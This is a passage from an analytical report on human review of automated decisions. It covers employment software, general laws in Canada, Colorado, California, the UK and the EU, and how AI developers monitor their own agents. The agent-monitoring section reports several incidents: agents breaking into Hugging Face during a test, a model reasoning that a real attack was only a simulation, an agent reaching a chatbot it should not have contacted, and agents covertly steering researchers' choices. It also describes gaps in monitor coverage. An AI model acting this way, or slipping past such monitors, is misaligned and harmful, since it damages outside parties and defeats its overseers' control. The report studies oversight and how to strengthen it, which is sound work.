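Workers also have limited power to enforce the law themselves, so enforcement will depend largely on the state. A state agency can demand records from an employer and compare many dismissals, which a single worker can't do. But it can inspect only a small share of workplaces, and it will often need a complaint to know where to look. Fewer workers will complain if they gain little by it.

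Employers object to the cost, which depends mostly on what corroboration involves. Suppose a company with 10,000 workers makes 2,000 disciplinary decisions a year that rest mainly on software. Spending an hour reviewing each one would cost $120,000 a year at $60 an hour, or $12 per worker. If the reviewer has to interview the worker and a supervisor and look for documents, five hours is more realistic, which raises the cost to $600,000. The company could reduce this by basing fewer minor warnings mainly on software, or by reserving the longer investigations for dismissals. It could also save money by having reviewers only glance at the software's records before signing.

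Critics worry about that last possibility because the corroborating evidence may come from the same machine. Suppose a warehouse scanner records no activity from a worker for 40 minutes, and the software recommends a warning. The reviewer opens the scanner's log, finds the 40-minute gap and confirms the recommendation. A dead scanner battery would have left the same gap, so the reviewer has checked that the software read the log correctly, but not that the worker was idle.

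How much this matters depends on where the errors come from. Suppose 100 of the company's 2,000 decisions are wrong, 70 because the data were wrong and 30 because the software misapplied a rule to accurate data. A reviewer who looks only at the machine's data can correct at most 30, however long they spend on the log. A maintenance record or a colleague's account might help with the other 70. The quickest source is often the worker, who can say that the battery died if someone asks before issuing the warning.

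## General laws on automated decisions in Canada, Colorado, California, the UK and the EU

Some laws on automated decisions cover many fields, so the same statute may apply to a mortgage, a school place and a job application. They differ most in what triggers human review. In Canada's federal government, review depends on a risk score for the whole system. In Colorado, California and the UK, the person affected usually has to request it. EU law restricts some decisions from the start and will require two people to confirm certain biometric matches.

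Two invented cases help to compare these laws. A lender's software refuses a woman a car loan because it recorded her monthly income as her annual income. A benefits agency's software refuses a man unemployment benefit because it credited him with the wages of someone with the same name. A person who checked the applicant's payslips could find either mistake in minutes.

### How Canada scores a system

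Canada adopted its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019. It applies to about 97 federal institutions, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It covers software that only assists an official as well as software that decides alone. The directive would cover the man's claim if a federal department handled it. The Canada Revenue Agency, which pays the child benefit, is exempt.

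The directive doesn't protect the woman because her lender is a private company, and Canada has no general AI law. *Canada Trends and Developments* (Arnold, Piovesan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the last attempt to pass one lapsed before the 2025 election, and that a privacy bill, C-36, followed in June 2026.

Before a department puts a system into use, it has to complete a questionnaire and publish the results. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about what the department has done to reduce it, worth up to 77. A system is level I if its risk score is up to 25% of the maximum, level II up to 50%, level III up to 75% and level IV above that. If the department earns at least 80% of the points for reducing risk, the tool takes 15% off the system's risk score.

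The April 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lets software decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but requires a human to make the final decision at levels III and IV. Amendments that the secretariat proposed in November 2024 kept this division. At level III or IV, an official would have to decide the man's claim before the department refused it, and the department would pay for that work. At level I or II, the man would have to challenge the refusal himself.

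Departments must monitor outcomes and offer recourse at every level. The 2023 text requires scheduled monitoring but doesn't specify a random sample or a number of files, so a department could choose a method that reveals little about its error rate.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed more demanding rules. Recourse would have to be timely, effective and easy to access. Departments would also record complaints, unexpected effects and every time a person overrode the system, and use those records to correct faults. A duty like this addresses what went wrong in Robodebt, where the department obeyed each tribunal ruling but went on averaging other people's incomes.

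### Where the score can go wrong

The deduction can remove the human decision-maker by lowering a system's level. Suppose a benefits system scores 95 of the 169 risk points, or 56%, which puts it at level III. If its department has earned 62 of the 77 points for reducing risk, the score falls to 80.75, or 48%, and the system drops to level II. The same can happen to any system with a risk score between 51% and about 58%. Some of the 77 points are for safeguards that could well prevent errors, such as checks on data quality. Others are for consultation and privacy, which do little to help a person whose record wrongly includes someone else's wages.

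The weighting also means that a system with severe effects can get a fairly low total if its technology is simple. The questions about the data are worth 55 points, slightly more than the 52 for the system's effects on people, and the type of decision adds at most 8. A system with the maximum score for its effects and the type of decision, and nothing elsewhere, would get 60 points, or 36%. That would put it at level II, where software can make the final decision. Few real systems would score like that, since one that decides something serious usually handles personal data too.

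If a department doesn't know the answer to a question, it must choose the option with the lowest score. This is prudent for questions about safeguards, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. It seems a mistake for questions about risk, because not knowing the answer lowers the assessed risk. For example, a department that has never found out how hard its refusals are to reverse would be assessed as if they were easy to reverse.

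Departments do not have to complete the questionnaire for every system, because the directive exempts software that only automates calculations or applies straightforward legal criteria, such as a minimum age of 18. Robodebt's averaging went beyond what the law allowed, so it ought to have counted as more than a calculation. But a department that thought of it as arithmetic could have concluded that no assessment was necessary.

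### Colorado's review on request

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers both lending and public benefits, and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. A business must tell people in advance that it uses automated technology in important decisions, though a prominent public notice is enough. If the technology materially influences a decision against someone, the business has 30 days to explain the decision, the technology's role in it and the person's rights.

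The woman could then ask how to correct her recorded income, and ask for a human review. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law* (2026) notes that the state's privacy law usually exempts data covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal law on financial privacy, but that lenders can't use this exemption to avoid the correction right. The right doesn't cover scores or predictions, so if her income were accurate and the model had misjudged her, only the human review could help.

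Under the act, the reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, must consider the relevant primary evidence available, and must not default to the software's output. In her case that evidence would include the payslips, so checking only the figure in the lender's database would not be enough.

She could ask for this review even if an employee had refused her, provided the software's output was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome. Colorado is more generous here than California, the UK or the EU, where the rules on automated decisions generally don't apply if a human was meaningfully involved before the refusal.

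It is unclear who has duties to the man under the Colorado act. The act covers decisions about public benefits, but places its duties on "a person doing business in Colorado". A contractor that runs the software probably fits that description, but a state agency may not. The act also excludes activities relating to fraud prevention technology. If software refused his claim because it suspected fraud, as Michigan's did, the agency could argue that he had no right to a review.

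Neither of them could sue under the act, because only the attorney general can enforce it. The attorney general must usually first give a business 60 days to correct a violation. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee, or about two days of work a week. With so little staff time for the whole state, the department will have to rely largely on complaints to find violations.

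### What "commercially reasonable" could exclude

A business has to provide the human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". This limit doesn't apply to the notice or to the instructions for correcting data. The act doesn't define the phrase, set a deadline for the review or specify whether the business may charge for it.

One way to read the phrase is to compare the cost of a review with what the business stands to gain from it. Suppose a lender earns $40 on a $500 loan, a review costs $25, and one review in ten leads to a loan. The lender gains an average of $4 from each $25 review, and could call the review commercially unreasonable. If it earns $3,000 on a mortgage, the average gain at the same rate is $300. On this reading, mortgage applicants would get reviews that applicants for $500 loans would not.

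The other way is to ask whether the business can afford the reviews as a whole. If the same lender makes 50,000 small loans a year and receives 1,000 requests, the reviews cost $25,000, about 1% of the $2 million it earns on those loans, which it would find hard to call unreasonable. This reading fits the act better, because a right to only the reviews that profit the business would add little to what it would do anyway.

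Even then, the limit could exclude some reviews. A small landlord who buys a tenant-screening score may be unable to get enough information from the vendor for a reviewer to understand the score. A business might also refuse a third request about the same decision when the applicant has no new evidence. Those exclusions would be sensible, but a business could misuse either one to refuse ordinary requests.

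The attorney general must adopt rules on the notices and the review by 1 January 2027, the day the act takes effect. National Law Review warns that businesses may see the final version only shortly before then. If the rules don't define what is reasonable, businesses will decide for themselves, and few applicants will be able to challenge them. A court order has suspended enforcement, but the act covers only decisions made from January onwards, so the order will affect people like these two only if it is still in force by then.

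### California's opt-out

From 1 January 2027, businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions must follow new rules from California's privacy regulator, according to Sourcepoint's *California CPPA Adopts Final ADMT Regulations as Netherlands Issues Human Intervention Guidance*. The rules cover lending decisions, but only where no human can change the software's output. They would therefore cover the woman if the lender's software decided alone, but not the man, because he applied to a government agency and the rules bind businesses.

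People can opt out of having the software decide. This differs from review on request because they opt out before there is any output to contest, so the woman would have to distrust the software before it made its mistake.

A business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a qualified human reviewer, who must know how to interpret the software's output and have the authority to change the decision. Most lenders will probably prefer appeals. Suppose 10,000 people apply and the software would refuse 3,000 of them. If 5% of all applicants opt out, staff must decide 500 applications, about 350 of which the software would have approved anyway. If 5% of refused applicants appeal, staff review only 150. Staff would handle more appeals than those 500 opt-outs only if more than one in six refused applicants appealed.

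Appeals also use the reviewers' time better, because every file they read is a refusal that someone disputes. But an appeal can't prevent the original mistake. If the woman needs the car to start a job on Monday, a successful appeal two weeks later may help her little.

### The UK's right of challenge

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the UK's restriction on automated decisions, which was previously the same as Article 22 of the GDPR. Wiggin's *Automated Decision-Making* reports that the UK government calls the result a "more permissive framework" for decisions made solely by software. An organisation may now use such decisions more widely if it tells people about the decisions and lets them give their side, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

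On 31 March 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, opened a consultation on draft guidance about the change. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026) quotes the regulator's view that the law has moved from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards".

For the woman, this may change little. A lender could already argue that automated decisions were necessary for a loan contract, which allowed it to leave the decision to software and provide a person on request. The change matters more where an organisation could not easily rely on an exception. Recruitment is a likely example, because a company can hardly claim that it needs software to reject applicants. The regulator has asked businesses to review how they use automated decisions in hiring. A rejected applicant who must now ask for a person usually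 does not know whether the rejection was a mistake.

Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls for Review of Automated Recruitment* notes that stricter limits still apply to sensitive data. Health data is in this category, so an agency would have less freedom to automate decisions on a disability benefit, where it needs medical records, than on the man's unemployment benefit. This rule sorts decisions by the kind of data they use, which is only a rough guide to the harm a mistake can do. A man who is wrongly refused unemployment benefit can lose his home, even if the decision involved no medical records.

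### Credit scores and face matches in the EU

In the EU, Article 22 would normally require a person to be involved before the lender refused the woman, unless one of its exceptions applied. But lenders often buy a credit score from another company. The lender could then say that its employee made the decision, and the scoring company could say that it only supplied a number. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. De Cooman's analysis of the judgment explains that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 when the lender relies heavily on it. The woman may therefore have rights against both the scoring company and the lender.

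She also needs to know what to contest. In February 2025 the same court clarified how much an organisation must explain about an automated decision, and how to weigh this against trade secrets, according to Rödl & Partner's *France* (2025). If the lender told her what income it had used, she would see the mistake at once, and the lender would not have to reveal how its model worked.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to ask for an explanation of a decision that relied on a high-risk AI system and seriously affected them. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness or their eligibility for public benefits. Homo Digitalis (2025), a Greek digital-rights group, discusses this right alongside the GDPR's restriction. Article 86 doesn't oblige anyone to reconsider the decision, so either applicant would need to use the GDPR or an ordinary appeal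 for that.

The act has a stricter rule for certain systems that identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. Article 14(5) generally forbids acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with exceptions for some police, border and asylum work.

A second verifier helps only to the extent that the two make different mistakes. Suppose a system produces 1,000 false matches and each verifier wrongly accepts 10% of them. If their mistakes are unrelated, about 10 false matches will get past both. If the same lookalikes fool them both, 100 will, the same number as with one verifier. Real results will probably fall in between, since some pairs of faces are hard for everyone. Hiding the first verifier's answer from the second should help.

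Neither right is much use in practice yet. Under the original timetable described by the European Commission, the duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight, were due to apply from August 2026 or August 2027. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit, benefits and biometrics, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 86 depends on the same high-risk category, so people will probably have to wait until December 2027 for those explanations too.

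### The two refusals compared

The table shows when a person would look at each case if software alone had made the refusal. The exception is Canada at levels III and IV, where an official must decide.

| Law | Refused car loan | Refused unemployment benefit | Who pays for the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | Not covered | Before the refusal at levels III and IV; otherwise after an appeal | The department |
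| Colorado, from 2027 | On request, if commercially reasonable | The same, if the act covers the agency | The business, though the act doesn't rule out a fee |
| California, from 2027 | Instead of the software after an opt-out, or on appeal | Not covered | The lender |
| UK | On request | On request | The lender or agency |
| EU, GDPR | Before the refusal, or on request under an exception | Before the refusal, or as the authorising law provides | The lender or agency |

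Under the GDPR, an organisation normally has a month to tell someone what it has done about their request, and it can't charge for this. The UK has kept these general terms. A month's wait is tolerable for a car loan, but someone without wages or benefits may miss a rent payment in that time.

Apart from Canada's upper two levels and the GDPR's basic restriction, these laws mostly require review only when someone requests it. The notices they require can raise awareness, but people still have to ask. They might well ask in these two cases, because both mistakes are easy to spot and prove. Someone whom a model has wrongly rated as a poor risk, using accurate data, has much less evidence of a mistake.

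### Matching the review to the stakes

European regulators also favour matching oversight to risk, as Canada's levels do. The EDPS's *Checklist on Human Intervention of ADM* (2026), from the supervisor that oversees data protection in EU institutions, recommends more formal and robust oversight where a decision is likely to put people's rights at high risk, and accepts lighter oversight for other decisions. The basic reasoning is hard to dispute, since an hour spent checking a deportation can prevent more harm than an hour spent checking a parking permit.

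But the average loss also depends on how often a system is wrong. Suppose one system's mistakes cost the affected person $20,000 each, and it is wrong in 0.1% of cases, an average loss of $20 per decision. Another system's mistakes cost $1,000 each, but it is wrong in 5% of cases, an average of $50 per decision. If reviewers are equally good at finding both kinds of error, an hour spent on the second system prevents more than twice as much loss, even though any ranking by stakes would put the first system higher. A department that monitored a random sample at every level would have the error rates it needs to notice this.

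Protecting people from the larger loss can also make sense even when the average loss is smaller. Most people can recover from losing $1,000, but losing $20,000 may bankrupt them, and some harms, such as a wrongful deportation, are hard to compensate at all. A rule based on stakes is also easier to apply to a new system, whose error rate nobody knows yet.

Canada assigns the level to the system, so the same rules apply to approvals and refusals. If a level III system handles 100,000 claims a year and officials spend ten minutes checking each, they need about 16,700 hours. If the system recommends refusing 20,000 of those claims, checking only the refusals would take about 3,300 hours. This would miss wrongful approvals, but the time saved would be enough to check the refusals of four more systems of the same size, including some at level II, where a person now reviews a decision only if the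 applicant appeals.

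## AI developers' monitoring of their own agents

Laws on automated decisions mostly protect a person who knows about a decision and can object to it. Inside an AI company, agents write code and run experiments that outsiders never see, so hardly anyone can ask for a review. OpenAI and Anthropic look for misconduct mainly by having other AI models review what the agents do, and people read very little of it.

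The amount of work explains much of this. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Reuters, September 2026) that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running on its own model, Claude, and doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August.

### What the monitor reads

An agent leaves a record, which developers call a trajectory or a transcript. It contains the instructions the agent received, the files and web pages it opened, the commands it ran and their results, and often the reasoning it wrote. A second model, the monitor, reads this record and looks for certain kinds of behaviour, such as an attempt to put company files on the public internet. The monitor needs the whole record because whether a command is harmless or alarming can depend on its context. Deleting a folder, for example, is routine if the user asked for it.

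The monitor then gives the record a severity rating. Most records go no further, and the more serious ones go to a person.

OpenAI said in March 2026 that its monitor covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. IT Brief Australia reports that the system had run for five months and processed tens of millions of records. About 1,000 set off moderate alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. OpenAI's safety and security teams reviewed these cases. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare behaviour such as coherent scheming, where a model works towards a hidden goal.

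OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged every case that employees reported separately, along with others they might have missed. This is encouraging, but the cases that employees notice may well be easier for a monitor to find too, and the comparison can't reveal misconduct that both missed.

The last 0.1% also matters, despite being a small share. If the total was 50 million records, 0.1% is 50,000, fifty times as many as people reviewed. OpenAI said these gaps were mainly in custom or local set-ups, so they are not a random sample of its agents' work, and the agents involved may have unusual permissions.

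Anthropic uses software to screen every action its agents attempt on its main platform before they carry it out. A separate monitor reads records afterwards. In August the screening software made more than a billion decisions and blocked about one action in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. That count includes any harmless actions blocked by mistake and leaves out harmful ones the software allowed.

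### Fifty records a week

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for hidden misbehaviour, has compiled what the companies disclose about this later check. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitor flags one or two records in every thousand, or roughly 100,000 a week. Other software filters and summarises the flagged records, and people read about 50 of them.

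If 100,000 flags a week are one or two in every thousand records, Anthropic's agents produce 50 to 100 million records a week. People read one flag in 2,000, which would be one record in every one to two million.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Records a machine read | Tens of millions in five months | 50–100 million a week |
| Records that went to people | About 1,000 in five months | About 50 a week |
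| The same, per week | About 46 | About 50 |
| Share that went to people | One in 10,000 to 100,000 | One in 1–2 million |

OpenAI's staff reviewed a far larger share of their agents' work than Anthropic's staff did, but both reviewed almost the same number of items because Anthropic's agents did much more work. The share reviewed by people will keep falling as agents do more, unless the companies hire more reviewers.

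The Anthropic figures come from two documents, so the calculation is rough. The figure of 50 is from a risk report that covers events up to mid-July 2026, and the flag rate is from a September post. Even if people at Anthropic had since begun reading ten times as many records, they would still see only one in 100,000 to 200,000.

When Anthropic wrote the risk report, its automated monitoring also covered less than OpenAI's. According to the security blog ai.rud.is (2026), only about half of the text handled by Anthropic's agent software went through the monitor that reads both the input and the model's answer.

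People can't feasibly read all 50 million records, which would take more than 200,000 full-time staff at ten minutes each. Reading only the 100,000 flagged records would take about 417 staff. A large company could afford that but would be unlikely to choose it if most flags were false alarms. One person can read 50 records in about a day. Because buying more computing is much easier than hiring thousands of reviewers, a company can have a machine read almost every record while people read almost none.

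Reading 50 flags a week can confirm at most 50 problems. If one in a thousand of the 100,000 weekly flags were serious, there would be 100 serious cases, and even a perfect filter would leave half of them unread.

These readings also don't show what the monitor missed, because people see only the records it flagged. Reading a random sample of the unflagged records would help people find common faults. But for a fault that occurs once in a million records, they would have to read about three million to have a 95% chance of finding one. At 50 records a week, that would take more than 1,000 years.

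Another difficulty is that a long job may be spread over many records. Thirty thousand agents running day and night work about five million hours a week. If they produce 50 to 100 million records a week, the average record covers three to six minutes of work. A monitor that reads records one at a time could therefore miss something that is visible only when they are read together.

### Using a cheap check first

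Developers also screen their customers' conversations, and they can reduce the cost by running a light check on every conversation and a heavier one only on those that look suspicious.

Suppose a heavy check would add 20% to the computation needed for every answer. If a light check that adds 0.5% runs first and sends 2% of exchanges to the heavy one, the two together add only 0.9% (0.5% plus 2% of 20%). But harmful exchanges that the light check misses never reach the heavy one. If the light check catches 90% of harmful exchanges and the heavy one catches 95% of those, together they catch 85.5%.

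Anthropic has published results for one light check. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes how Claude answers a customer and then immediately writes a short assessment that the customer doesn't see. In it, Claude notes whether the conversation may involve harm, what kind, and how urgent the case is. The system has run on a large part of Claude's traffic since June 2026 and doesn't block anything.

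With the model Claude Fable 5, these assessments caught 78% of the conversations that a heavier classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The reported false-positive rate was 1%. The 78% doesn't account for harmful conversations that both checks missed, because it covers only those the heavier classifier flagged.

When harm is rare, a false-positive rate of 1% can still mean that most flags are wrong. Suppose the heavier classifier would flag 1,000 of a million conversations. The assessments would find 780 of them and also flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 7% of their flags would be right. A team of human readers could not realistically review that many flags, but a second automated check could, because it would have to examine only about 1% of the traffic.

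### Records that the developer's staff can't read

Some customers don't let a developer keep their conversations or have its employees read them. A bank or hospital, for example, may use Claude on condition that Anthropic retains nothing. Anthropic could still screen each request as it arrived, but this could miss an attack made up of several requests that each look harmless.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes a monitoring system that Anthropic began testing publicly in November 2026. The customer stores the conversations in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Automated monitors look for patterns across the conversations. If they find a pattern, they create a case file without the prompts or answers, and the customer's security team investigates. Staff at Anthropic and the cloud provider can't read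 the conversations.

This design sends alerts to the customer, and no one at the developer reviews the conversations. This may work well when an agent has gone beyond what its user wanted, because the customer's security team knows its own systems and wants to stop the damage. It works less well if the customer is misusing the model, since the alert goes to the organisation responsible. Anthropic's staff also can't read a sample of these conversations to learn how often the monitors are wrong. Anthropic would have to rely on customers to report back, or test the monitors on invented conversations.

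### Learning from someone else's report

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking a cybersecurity test. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI's 99.9% monitoring coverage was for internal coding, so it doesn't show whether a monitor was reading the records of this test.

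OpenAI's disclosure of its failure led Anthropic to begin reviewing its own test records two days later, on 23 July. Anthropic found that its models had also caused incidents, the earliest in April, about three months before anyone noticed. This account comes from a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, which summarised what the company had told him.

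The records already existed, but storing them all did not mean that they had all been checked. In one case, the model Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". If it wrote this reasoning into its record, a monitor reading that passage would have had good reason to raise an alert.

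Casar's letter argues that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggests its systems would have caught the incidents. That is a fair reading of a three-month silence, although nobody can know what a later review would have found. The blogger thezvi similarly objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's August risk report relies partly on the argument that monitoring would reveal models that misbehave widely, yet Anthropic had overlooked these incidents until events at OpenAI prompted a search.

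Hugging Face acted as a fire alarm, first for OpenAI and then, indirectly, for Anthropic. It was unusually well placed to do so because it is a technology company that could detect an intrusion and was willing to announce it. A small business might never notice an intrusion, or might not realize that an AI agent was involved. When harm stays inside the developer, as with a sabotaged experiment, there is no outside victim to report it.

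On 31 August, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended its automated after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its advanced agents. It had also paused the riskier simulated tasks it uses to train new models and built a classifier to monitor those tasks. Some stayed paused until people could review them.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports another gap at Anthropic, where a setting meant only for internal use had switched off the filters on contractors' conversations. The setting had also switched off the logging of suspicious conversations, so they never reached a reviewer. Anyone who calculated coverage from the logs would have unknowingly left these conversations out of the total, making the figure misleading.

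Anthropic later had a model reread every message people had sent in the affected period. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. At ten minutes each, people could read all 1,197 in about 200 hours.

### Planting flaws to test the whole chain

Serious misconduct is too rare for a random sample to measure, so Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws, much as Evans and colleagues planted cancers among X-rays. A company would plant flaws throughout its agents' work, such as a code change that creates a backdoor, and report the share that got past both the monitors and the human reviewers. American airports already project images of fictitious weapons onto security staff's X-ray screens, and clinical laboratories have to test samples without knowing the results, which the regulator already knows.

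Suppose a company plants 200 flaws. The monitor flags 180, the filter passes 90 of those to people, and people recognise 72.

| Stage | Flaws that reach it | Flaws lost there |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 200 | 20 |
| Filter and summary | 180 | 90 |
| Human reader | 90 | 18 |

The chain catches 36% of the flaws, although the monitor alone scores 90% and the readers 80%. A company that tested only its monitor would get a reassuring result and overlook the stage where it misses the most flaws.

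Apollo has planted failures in real agent records to test monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers who follow the monitors. Anthropic acknowledged that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its summaries and human review, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work. The gap Apollo describes is real, though Apollo has some interest in promoting the kind of tests it carries out.

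There are reasons to doubt that people would do well. At Anthropic, human reviewers see a record only after software has filtered and summarised it, so a poor summary can hide a problem. Pistillo and colleagues also cite a trial in which people made research decisions with the help of AI agents. The researchers had secretly assigned each agent an option to favour, and people chose that option 86% of the time. How much the agents swayed them depends on how often they would have chosen it anyway. If they were choosing between two equally attractive options, that would be half the time, and the effect would still be large.

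Planted flaws take up reviewers' time. If reviewers read 50 records a week and five of those contain a planted flaw, showing them 90 planted flaws takes 18 weeks. The test also covers only the kinds of flaw that someone thought to plant. Reviewers who suspect a test may look harder than usual, in which case the result will overstate how well they normally catch flaws.

A company can also learn from defects it discovers without looking for them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracing each known defect back to see how much human and machine review it had received and how long it took to discover. This requires few resources and uses real mistakes, but it happens after the damage and misses defects that nobody has found.

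### From action to correction

Pistillo and colleagues' second measure is the time from an agent's action to its correction. They divide it into the time until the action is flagged, the time until a person attends to the flag, and the time that person takes to fix the problem.

In September 2026, an OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot that it should not have been able to contact. According to the times OpenAI published, its monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that. Almost nine-tenths of the total time passed after the review began, so an instant flag would have saved at most 15 minutes. Giving the reviewer the authority and tools to pause a run immediately might have saved much more, though the published times don't show what caused the delay.

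The case also suggests that problems are found much sooner where monitoring is switched on. OpenAI's system found this one in minutes, whereas Anthropic's incident in April went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic takes longer than minutes to review even the records that its monitor flags. The company says these reviews almost always take place within a few days when a model is new and within a week otherwise, which is a long time for an agent that can run hundreds of commands in an hour.

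A sudden rush of flags could make the wait longer, but the example Pistillo and colleagues give is too pessimistic. They suppose that an incident produces 5,000 flags and people can review 50 a week, so clearing them would take about two years. According to their paper, though, Anthropic's monitor already produces 100,000 flags in an ordinary week, and software removes nearly all of them before anyone reads them. Another 5,000 would add only 5%. A backlog would build up only if most of the new flags got through the filter, and reviewers could then treat many of them as one incident. The risk is still worth measuring, because a filter that discards ordinary false alarms may also discard the first signs of a real attack.

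### Auditing what the researchers understand

All of these checks depend at some point on a person being able to recognise that something is wrong, which is becoming harder as agents do more of the work. By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its own software. An employee who has approved thousands of lines without understanding them is poorly placed to make the final check, however much time the company allows for review.

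Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose testing how well a company's staff understand a sample of its research. Independent auditors would choose and study a piece of research, such as a completed experiment or a change to how the company trains a model. They would then call in the people responsible at short notice and question them for perhaps ninety minutes, much as examiners question a doctoral candidate. Staff could use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to answer the questions.

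At least one person in the group would have to be able to explain each important part, including the design, how the software behaves and why the team made its main choices. Nobody would have to explain the internal workings of a neural network, since the whole field knows little about them. A team would fail if its understanding had even one critical gap. The company would then have to stop releasing anything that depended on the work, even for internal use, until the team could show that it understood the work. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its authority to release anything. Teams could appeal to a review board, but the restrictions would stay in force during the appeal.

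Some evidence suggests that understanding is declining. Bodkin and colleagues found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code while people wrote fewer review comments per line, which may mean that reviewers paid less attention or that the code was cleaner. They also cite randomised experiments in which AI help left programmers with a weaker grasp of an unfamiliar software library. Neither finding shows how well senior staff at OpenAI or Anthropic understand their own projects, which is what the audits would measure.

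A team that can't explain its work is unlikely to notice when an agent has quietly changed what the experiment measures. An audit can't establish whether the work is correct, however, because a team may make mistakes in an experiment it understands, and code that nobody understands may run without fault.

Auditors could choose some cases by risk, such as those where an agent produced a lot of code and people made few comments. Bodkin and colleagues want others chosen at random. If a quarter of all contributions would fail, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. For the same chance, the company would need 44 audits at a failure rate of 10% and 90 at 5%. These figures hold only if auditors recognise every failure. If they recognised only 60%, 17 audits at the 25% failure rate would still give about a 94% chance.

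Seventeen audits a quarter would be manageable. If two auditors each spent three days preparing every case, preparation would take 816 hours, which is less than two people work in a quarter. The meetings would add about 100 hours if two staff members attended each one.

A sample this small is much better for detecting a problem than for estimating how common it is. If four of the 17 failed, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 50%. If all 17 passed, the rate could still be as high as 16%. The company would need 59 passes in a row to be 95% confident that the rate was below 5%.

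## Dividing a review budget between machine checks, samples and requests

An organisation that can't afford to have people read every output can combine machine checks, random samples and reviews on request. How much it should spend on each depends on what a human check costs, how good the machine checks are, and whether the aim is to find errors or to count them. The figures in the budget below are invented.

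### A budget for a million outputs

A system produces a million outputs, of which 1,000 are wrong. A machine check costs $0.002 per output, catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 1% of the correct outputs. It flags 800 wrong outputs and 9,990 correct ones, and reviewers read all 10,790 at $5 each. They also read 2,000 outputs drawn at random from those the machine did not flag. Another 510 outputs are reviewed because affected people ask. Each of these reviews costs $20, because a contested case takes longer, and they reveal 10 errors that the machine missed. Assume for now that the reviewers are always right.

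| Check | Outputs people read | Cost | Errors found | Cost per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine check, then reading its flags | 10,790 | $55,950 | 800 | $70 |
| Random sample of unflagged outputs | 2,000 | $10,000 | 0.4 | $25,000 |
| Reviews on request | 510 | $10,200 | 10 | $1,020 |
| Total | 13,300 | $76,150 | about 810 | $94 |

If the organisation spent the same $76,150 on random human checks, people would read 15,230 outputs and find about 15 errors. Reading all one million outputs would find all 1,000 errors but cost $5 million.

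About two-thirds of the budget pays people to read false alarms. If the machine wrongly flagged 0.5% of sound outputs instead of 1%, the organisation would save about $25,000 without missing any more errors. A looser setting might catch 90% of the errors but wrongly flag 3% of sound outputs. People would then have to read 20,080 more flags, at a cost of $100,400, to find 100 more errors, or about $1,000 for each extra error. The average cost of an error found through flags would still be only about $174. The organisation should therefore compare the harm an error does with the cost of finding one more error, not with the average cost.

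*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sets such thresholds automatically. It sends each item to a fast model, a slower reasoning model or a human expert, depending on how uncertain the label is, and keeps the share of wrong labels below a chosen limit with high probability. On standard benchmarks, it cut the cost of labelling by 78.51%.

The price of human reading matters even more than the threshold. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports that classifying a TikTok comment as hate speech or not cost about $0.001 with a model and $0.083 with a crowdworker. At $0.083 a reading, people could check all million outputs for $83,000, only slightly more than the mixed budget above. The $5 in the example would buy six minutes of a reader's time at $50 an hour, which is more realistic for an insurance claim than for a short comment.

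Human readers also make mistakes. If they recognised only 80% of the errors they saw, they would correct about 648 errors within the budget. Cytologists missed more abnormalities when these were rare, so readers should recognise a larger share of the errors in the flagged outputs, about 7% of which are wrong, than in the whole batch, where 0.1% are.

### What the random sample is for

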